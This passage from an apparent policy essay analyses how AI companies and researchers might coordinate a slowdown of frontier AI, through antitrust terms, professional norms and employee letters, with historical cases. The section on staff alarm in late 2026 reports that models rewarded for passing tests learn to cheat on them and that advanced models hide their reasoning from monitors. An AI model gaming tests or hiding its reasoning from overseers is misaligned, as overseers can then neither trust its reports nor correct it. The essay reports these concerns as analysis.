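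The objection has support from both left and right. David Sacks had already raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", although it too proposes a way to structure talks about safety.

### How strong the objection is

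A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public. The American Conservative alludes to the story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on moral grounds. The bootleggers' support did not show that the Baptists were wrong, but it was a good reason to read the proposed law carefully. The same is true when AI companies support rules they could profit from.

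The companies' behaviour also doesn't fully fit the cartel theory. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 while their rivals continued, which a company interested only in profit would have little reason to do. But this doesn't show how they would behave under an agreement.

A longer slowdown would probably save companies more money. In the earlier example, a company that delayed for six weeks lost $0.6 billion in revenue even though its rival waited too, so the delay would be profitable only if it cut costs by more than that. A developer that has already rented its chips can't save much in six weeks, but over several years it could rent fewer chips and build fewer data centres. The cartel objection is therefore much stronger against a long or indefinite agreement than against a short one.

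Rules can spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Swope's plan also had a threshold, of 50 employees, according to The American Conservative. But exempting small companies from a cost gives them an advantage over large ones. A well-funded newcomer that wants to train a frontier model is a harder case, because it would face the same limits as companies that already have customers and a lead. Fewer firms might race less recklessly, which is a reason to tolerate some of this harm to competition, but that argument would also be very convenient for the existing firms.

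As the comparison with the railways shows, a cartel and a sincere safety agreement both need a way to catch cheats, so the presence of inspectors isn't enough to tell them apart. That requires looking at what the agreement restricts, who wrote it and when it ends.

### Terms that would answer the objection

An exemption could require a public authority to approve each joint limit, so that companies could not choose one that suited only themselves. Each limit would apply for a short fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and end early if the developers passed a stated safety test. Any renewal would need new evidence. New companies could join on the same terms, and participants could not discuss prices or customers. To reduce conflicts of interest, the authority could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies.

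The Schiff-Banks bill puts the burden of proof on the companies and requires advance notice, but it sets no time limit, and the public could not see the notice. Its explicit ban on fixing prices or dividing up markets applies to information sharing, while joint delays depend on the exclusive-purpose test. A delay that also saved the companies a great deal of money might fail that test, but somebody would first have to learn about it and sue. Publishing a summary of each notice would make this easier and still let the companies keep technical details secret.

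Congress could instead write the limits itself or authorize an agency to do so, leaving less for the companies to negotiate among themselves. Capture would still be possible, because the companies would lobby over the details, as Anthropic is already doing with its draft bill. Charlie Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Lobbying over a public bill at least lets opponents see the terms and object before they take effect.

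Any bill that has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that it is still unclear how lawmakers will use it.

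## How reputation can coordinate researchers

Engineers don't need an antitrust exemption to refuse to help train a dangerous model. If enough of them refuse, their employer may have to slow down, even without an agreement with its rivals. But the employer will probably replace an engineer who refuses alone, so researchers have a coordination problem too.

In reputational coordination, members of a profession admire colleagues who keep a shared standard, and decline to hire, publish or work with those who don't. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes a norm as a "soft constraint", which people are free to break but usually have an interest in keeping. A successful norm sustains itself, because people benefit from following it or have come to believe in it.

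### Law, contracts, unions and private conscience

A professional standard lacks the legal backing that lets courts enforce a law against people who don't care what their colleagues think. An employment contract can even work against the standard. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, notes that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which limit what employees can say publicly even after they leave. A union may win its members a binding contract by bargaining with their employer. A reputation has no legal force, but it stays with a researcher who changes employers.

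Someone who turns down a job for reasons of conscience without telling anybody may be admirable, but this doesn't help researchers coordinate, because the others can't take it into account. Suppose ten engineers would each refuse to work on a model if at least four of the others also refused. They may all carry on working if they keep their views to themselves, but all ten can refuse once they know one another's views.

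### What a professional standard needs

Reputation can coordinate researchers only if they can state a shared standard and see whether others keep it. A possible standard for AI researchers is "do not help train a model that has failed its safety review". Researchers who break the standard must lose some standing that they care about. The employers, journals, conferences and funders who control careers must also act on what they know about who breaks it.

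To apply this rule, researchers would have to agree on who does the review, since a company that reviewed its own models could just pass them. They would also have to agree on what counts as helping. The rule clearly covers the person who writes the training code, but perhaps not the technician who replaces a broken chip. A workable version might name an outside evaluator and apply to anyone who knew the review's result and worked directly on the training run.

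It would be harder to see who had broken the rule, because companies train models in private and a researcher can leave a project off a CV. Embedded evaluators could report that a model had failed and that training had continued, as long as their terms let them publish this. Their report would identify the company but not the people. Some companies list a model's contributors in its technical report, so outsiders could identify many of them.

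Losing standing would matter most to researchers who depend on invitations, references and co-authors. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company and expects to stay there has less reason to fear what outsiders think.

Employers could ask applicants whether they had worked on a model that failed its review. Conferences could require authors to declare that their model had passed, and funders could require the same of grant recipients. Employers would probably have the most influence, because frontier developers keep much of their work out of journals. But each employer would have to decide for itself, since an agreement among rivals not to hire certain people could break antitrust law. Accused researchers would also need a fair chance to respond, because otherwise a false rumour could end a career.

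A weakness in one of these conditions can make the others ineffective. Suppose an engineer would earn an extra $300,000 by working on a model that failed its review, but would lose $2 million over a career if every gatekeeper then turned the engineer away. The expected loss is $2 million times the chance of discovery times the share of gatekeepers who apply the rule.

| Chance of discovery | 20% of gatekeepers apply the rule | 50% apply it | All apply it |
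|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | $360,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |

Even unanimous gatekeepers could not deter an engineer who cared only about money if the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, but a fifth of them would be enough if it were 90 per cent. People who want the standard to succeed may therefore achieve more by making conduct visible than by recruiting the last few gatekeepers.

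### Baum on rules and motives

Many researchers care about more than money, and some would follow a safety standard even if nobody were watching. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures require or forbid certain designs, or change what researchers gain from them. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe AI.

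Extrinsic measures generally rest on the assumption that researchers would not choose the safe design by themselves, so someone has to check on them and punish violations. Baum worries that researchers who resent a rule may look for ways around it, and that enough resentment can make the outcome worse than having no rule. His example is a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag, which some people think would lead to more flag burning in protest. By contrast, laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work even though the authorities rarely enforce them.

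Engineers who thought a limit on compute was pointless might try to build a more dangerous model with the permitted amount, while engineers who believed in the limit might tell an inspector that their employer was cheating. Baum thinks researchers' attitudes can determine whether regulation succeeds, but he does not conclude that governments should give up on it.

His evidence comes mostly from fields such as environmental protection, because little research existed on how to promote safe AI. Cleaning up after a dog takes little effort, whereas an AI company might have to give up billions of dollars to follow a rule, so the comparison may make goodwill look more powerful than it is. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) offers some theoretical support. It uses psychological theory to predict that rewards strengthen developers' own motivation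 to act accountably and that sanctions weaken it, but it does not measure how developers behave.

Baum suggests several intrinsic measures. Groups of researchers can openly promote safe AI until others in the field come to expect it. People whom researchers respect can argue for safe AI and avoid describing AI development as a race with a winner. Researchers who have publicly said they care about safety may also feel uncomfortable acting otherwise, especially if someone reminds them of what they said.

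Reputational coordination uses both extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Baum counts social sanctions, such as refusing to hire someone, as extrinsic because the penalty comes from outside, although they can also teach people what their profession expects. A boycott could therefore provoke the same resentment as a law. Praise has the advantage that people come forward to claim it, while they try to hide what would bring them blame. Askell and colleagues think that both praise and criticism can change how companies see their risks and opportunities. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) urges scientists to develop ethical norms for AI research, and to use and draw attention to developers who follow them.

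### The pause in genetic engineering

The best-known success of scientific self-restraint is the moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought seven scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their open letter asked researchers to postpone the experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

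According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered experiments that would create self-copying DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and experiments that would join self-copying DNA to DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The group published its appeal in Science and Nature. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no other case of such self-policing since 1939, when some physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

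Many scientists protested. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale had complained at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where they refined the moratorium and lifted part of it. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year and made them a condition of its grants.

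For about seven months, researchers followed an international rule without a treaty or compensation for the work they gave up. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The letter named specific experiments in a small field, where scientists would probably have heard about a violation. The pause was expected to end soon, and no biotechnology company was yet earning money from the banned work. Berg's group also did not plan to rely on reputation alone, since the letter asked the National Institutes of Health to set up a committee to oversee research and write guidelines.

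*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The Soviet Union joined the convention but still ran a large secret weapons programme. Because the work was secret, the scientists involved could hardly lose standing abroad for it.

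Later, when a tool called CRISPR made genes much easier to edit, scientists made a similar call for restraint and then held a conference. But in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. As in the unilateralist's curse, one person with a different view of the risk could break a rule that nearly everyone else kept.

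### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as professors in mainland China and Hong Kong.

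*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) includes the full letter. The signatories would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president gave this assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

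A small group obtained a public promise from KAIST, a major university, in five days. KAIST depended on the esteem of other researchers, and the letter specified exactly what it had to do to regain it. Joining the boycott also required little sacrifice, since none of the listed signatories worked in South Korea and most could probably do without visiting KAIST.

The effect on research is much less certain. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST denied ever intending to work on autonomous weapons. If that was true, it gave up nothing by promising not to. The researchers accepted the president's word, and the joint centre could go on with other military work. Walsh thought some of that work was legitimate, such as using robots to clear minefields.

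The boycott does show that researchers can apply a standard across borders. Chinese and Western scientists also met in Beijing in March 2024 to discuss "red lines" for AI safety, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024). Chatham House thinks such meetings can keep a dialogue going while governments are rivals, but it warns that policymakers can co-opt scientists, who may also bring their own political biases. A Chinese scientist who agrees to a red line in Beijing may also have little chance to protest if a state laboratory crosses it.

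### Google employees and Project Maven

The campaign against Project Maven was closer to union bargaining, because employees were trying to change a decision by their own company. Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter opposing it. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

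Belfield attributes such successes to AI researchers' shared culture and to their bargaining power, which came from a shortage of people with their skills and could disappear if that shortage ended. Google also relied on the goodwill of ordinary consumers, and Belfield contrasts it with Palantir, which depends more on large clients. Palantir later took over work on Maven, so the Google employees had mostly changed which company did the work.

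The victory did not settle Google's policy for long either. In August 2018 employees learned that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and protested again. Two of them wrote that organising against each new project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google's 2018 principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, but the company dropped that promise in February 2025. A standard that researchers have to defend again each time is better suited to stopping a single contract than to limiting AI development for years.

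### Hiring as a way to spread safety practices

Researchers can also influence companies by choosing where to work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because companies needed them and there were too few to go around.

In his November essay, Amodei describes how he tries to use reputation to influence other companies. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many of them joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". He believes that customers and the media can sometimes exert similar pressure. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top".

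If this works, it avoids some of the difficulties of an agreement between companies. Each rival copies the practice for its own benefit, so nobody has to promise anything or ask for an antitrust exemption, and researchers don't need to punish anyone.

But this is Amodei's own account, and it flatters the company he runs. In describing the process, he doesn't say which practices spread this way, or when. Candidates may also give an admirable reason for a choice they made partly for pay or the quality of the research.

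Independent evidence supports parts of this account. A small British survey cited by Belfield suggested that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. This suggests that AI workers act on such concerns, but not that companies change their practices as a result. Companies do sometimes copy one another, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators too quickly for new recruits to have been the cause. A better test would compare when rivals adopted a practice with what departing candidates had told them beforehand.

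Hiring probably spreads practices more easily when they do little to slow a company down. A company can publish a safety report without losing much ground, so it may do so to attract a few good recruits. A long delay could set it back more than those recruits would help. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause because of its competitors, so the pledge evidently had not slowed them enough.

Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A researcher who joins Anthropic because it is careful also helps it build more capable models, and rivals may respond to those models at least as strongly as to its safety practices.

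### The employees' letter of July 2026

The largest public attempt at coordination among AI company staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. More than 1,000 people signed at first. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported a higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The eventual 1,386 signers equal a little over a quarter of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies in 2025. The share of technical staff who signed is probably lower, because some signers do other kinds of work and the companies have grown since, but still substantial.

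Many of them hold senior posts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they include Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind signed too. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

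The signers wanted US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that leaving out that request, using the word "pacing" and not detailing the catastrophe allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

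OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the aim of the letter. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said in a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development. He said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

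John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The ten engineers in the earlier example lacked such common knowledge. Employees of Google and OpenAI had already used the same idea in another letter in 2026, which opposed pressure from the Department of War to relax limits on military AI. They wrote that the government's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

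*Pacing the Frontier* makes its signers' opinions known but sets no standard of conduct. The signers did not promise to refuse any work, so they can go on building the next model without breaking their word. Signing also carried little risk at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. The letter could still be useful if its signers later face a more specific rule, because colleagues could remind any who resist the rule of what they said in July.

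## What limits the influence of researchers

The signers of the July letter asked for tools to slow AI development, but they have not had to agree on when to use them. A professional norm would require that agreement, and surveys suggest it would be hard to reach.

### Disagreement about the pace

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the respondents had all published at top AI venues. One question asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. The wording in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The table compares the answers from 2023 with those that AI Impacts collected in December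 2024, as given in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). (Portfolio's figures add up to 97 per cent.)

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

Fear of careless rivals can't easily explain these answers, because respondents had to imagine everyone changing speed together. In the 2024 round, 51 per cent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. Only 34 per cent wanted a slower pace, so many researchers apparently think the danger is this large and still don't want to slow down.

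Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited to take the survey responded, and they did so before the incidents of 2026. Staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The survey therefore reflects the views of the wider profession more than those of the people who train the largest models.

Opinion may have changed since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 AI researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development. With so few respondents, even a random sample could be off by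 about ten percentage points.

Researchers also worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists, and the second, the centralisation of power, on 23.5 per cent. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might oppose a rule that restricted frontier AI to a few approved companies, even if the rule made accidents less likely.

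Researchers agree more about the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they suggested different remedies, and thought some might be worse than the problem.

Researchers can support a norm without agreeing on the probability of disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research, so a standard requiring companies to spend more on safety could attract people who also want faster progress. A minority could also be enough to uphold a norm if it included most of the engineers a training run depends on. But a standard that limited the pace of AI development would face open opposition within the profession.

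### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Researchers cannot apply a standard, even an agreed one, to work they cannot see. Meta, Google and OpenAI once let their researchers share breakthroughs with rivals and academics, but NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* reports that this has ended. Seventeen of the researchers Field interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Researchers at other companies might not know that such systems existed.

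Employment terms can discourage staff from disclosing what they know. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It released former employees from these promises in 2024, after the terms became public. Ordinary confidentiality agreements are sometimes reasonable, since a full description of a dangerous training run might help someone else repeat it.

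Some laws now override such agreements. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, and the largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, including those who go public in limited circumstances such as imminent danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide.

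These laws help information reach regulators more than they help it reach other researchers. An engineer in California could lawfully warn the attorney general about a reckless project but might still break a contract by warning the organisers of a conference. The California law may not protect engineers who train models rather than check their safety. Where no law limits the pace of development, a company may speed up without doing anything that a whistleblower can report.

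Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress surprised even its own team. But Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this acceleration, and other researchers would need that analysis to judge how urgent the problem was.

### Pay in shares

AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An engineer who received $4 million in shares, a quarter of which vested each year, would give up $3 million by leaving after one year. If the engineer instead stayed, kept all the shares and persuaded the company to slow down, and the delay lowered the share price by 10 per cent, the engineer would lose $400,000.

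Even public criticism by colleagues might affect the share price. Anthropic's shares first fell below their initial offer price in premarket trading on the day in November that Axios reported alarm among staff, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall.

Wealth can also make people more independent. If the company's rules allow, a researcher whose shares have vested can sell them and live on the money. Belfield observed that many technology workers could afford to leave and find a similarly well-paid job elsewhere. The people most likely to stay silent because of their shares are therefore those who joined recently or who expect the price to rise a great deal.

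### What a resignation changes

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

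Coxon saw no responsible way for any company to build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

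He was probably right. Suppose a project has 300 equally productive critical staff, and the company needs six months to replace anyone who leaves. One resignation would then set the project back by about 15 hours. If 60 people left together, the delay would be about five weeks, or longer if the company struggled to hire so many at once. But if all 60 joined a rival, they might speed up its project by as much as they had slowed the old one.

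Resignations can also leave a company with less cautious staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda's reason for staying is sensible for someone whose safety work a successor would do badly or not at all, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who mainly makes models more capable. (Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.)

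Belfield borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an organisation, and "voice", trying to change it from within. Coxon's exit prompted others to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation. Coxon may have influenced it, but Amodei already had reasons to write it after the July break-in and the employees' letter.

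In late November Axios reported wider alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Many employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to a later Axios article that Ya Libnan republished. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives two main reasons for the alarm. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

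In response, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back a model even when this was costly. In his November essay, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting and disclosed the six-week training delay. It is plausible that worried staff helped cause the delay, but the reports do not establish this.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees also feared their executives would put commercial interests before safety. They had reason to be careful about saying so openly. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* mentions that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. It gives no reason for the dismissals, so they are not evidence of retaliation, but other employees might still take them as a warning. Anonymous criticism is safer, but it doesn't tell colleagues who would join them in refusing to work.

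Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies overestimate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could simply stop. If he is right, employees could demand that their own company stop without waiting for staff elsewhere. But they would still have to persuade executives who think that stopping would give the lead to a less careful developer.

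### Standards shared by Chinese and Western researchers

Belfield's analysis concentrates on researchers in the United States and Europe. A norm that only they followed would have little influence on a Chinese developer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, have tried to establish a wider one. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. In their view, no AI system should:

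- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of these lines.

This is much more specific than a promise to develop AI responsibly, and it shows that scientists on both sides can agree on which kinds of behaviour are dangerous. But they didn't appoint anyone to decide when a system had crossed a line. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as serious, and Chinese and American scientists could reasonably disagree about that.

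Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai focused more on verification. The best-known participants are senior academics, who can draw attention to a standard but cannot make a company's engineers follow it. A red line would have more force if staff at leading Chinese and American companies promised not to work on a system that crossed it.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle in China than one would expect. Foreign researchers can test China's open-weight models more thoroughly than an American model whose weights the company withholds. The engineers who build the Chinese models may also value a reputation abroad. But none of this lets outsiders see into a secret state project.

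### What the 2023 pause letter changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no pause followed. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

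The 1974 letter on genetic engineering came from scientists who worked in the field they wanted to pause, so they could begin by giving up their own experiments. Most signers of the 2023 letter on AI did not train frontier models, so they were asking other people to stop, and the companies could ignore them without losing staff.

The letter had some political effect. In April 2023 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of its concerns, and called for a world summit on AI. The next month Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit followed in November. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already brought AI to politicians' attention, so the letter deserves only part of the credit. It probably made extreme risks easier to discuss in public, which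 is an achievement but far from what it asked for.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a similar experience. By 2020, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed their 2015 open letter. Belfield credits this community with putting the weapons firmly on the international agenda, but it had not obtained a ban.

According to Belfield, experts are also more likely to influence policy when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when they have access to decision-makers, are credible and are more united than their opponents. It helps to act early, before politicians have settled into opposing positions. He warned that experts' opportunity to influence policy could shrink as AI became more political. This seems to be happening in the United States. Mowshowitz describes personal attacks there on people associated with AI safety as an attempt to polarise the public against them.

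But political attention also gives researchers new allies. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called delaying action until the following year indefensible. In testimony to Congress, employees could describe specific dangers, which open letters rarely do, and lawmakers could turn their concerns into requirements that also apply to companies whose staff didn't sign a letter.

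### AI that does the researchers' work

Belfield explained that researchers' bargaining power depends on companies being unable to replace them or carry on with only a few of them. In 2020 he expected universities to train more researchers, which might weaken this power if demand did not keep up. AI systems that do research could weaken it much faster.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

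Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. People still supervised that work. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of how much the company depends on researchers, since a person may spend a week deciding what to build and then leave Claude to write thousands of lines in an afternoon. METR, an outside group, estimates that Anthropic's use of AI caused most of the company's recent acceleration, which supports the trend but not these percentages.

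How much leverage researchers lose to AI depends on whether every project needs the work that only humans can still do. Suppose half of a company's researchers refuse to work, and nobody takes over their tasks. The table shows how much research the company would lose, depending on the share of the work that AI could do without researchers.

| Share AI can do alone | Loss if AI's projects need no people | Loss if every project needs people |
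|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 26% | 37% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |

If AI can complete whole projects, a refusal by researchers that would once have halved a company's research would eventually reduce it by only a tenth. If every project still needs a person at some stage, the refusal would be as damaging as before. Each researcher might even become harder to do without, because fewer of them would be handling more work. But a company that needed only a few dozen people could choose them for their loyalty and pay them extremely well.

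Automation could also weaken researchers' shared culture, the other source of their influence. Belfield already worried that a larger workforce, whose members had not all attended the same small conferences, might be less united. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to protect, so it would not follow a norm out of fear of losing colleagues' respect.

Researchers who want to slow development have a reason to act while companies still depend on them. They could refuse to work on the next model unless their employer gives evaluators access that it cannot later revoke, or supports a law requiring such access. These protections could last after the company no longer needs most of the researchers who demanded them.

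## Whether all three levels are necessary

If companies soon need only a few researchers, a strategy that relies on researchers could lose one of its supports. How much this matters depends on whether governments, companies and researchers are all necessary in the first place. The argument that they are has four steps:

1. A global strategy fails if anyone able to break it does so.
2. States, companies and researchers can each break it.
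3. None of these groups can reliably bind the others in time.
4. All three must therefore coordinate.

The word "must" is ambiguous here. Coordination at a given level is strictly necessary if no strategy could ever succeed without it, so a single conceivable exception would refute a claim of strict necessity. It is practically necessary if no strategy is likely to succeed without it, given the governments, companies and technology that exist now. The practical claim depends on what each group can do, so an imagined exception doesn't refute it.

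### What it takes to break the rule

A forbidden training run usually needs a government that permits or overlooks it, an organisation that pays for it and people with the skill to carry it out. If any one of these reliably refused, the run would not happen, so complete coordination at a single level, everywhere in the world, would be enough. The case for combining the levels is that coordination is far from complete at any of them.

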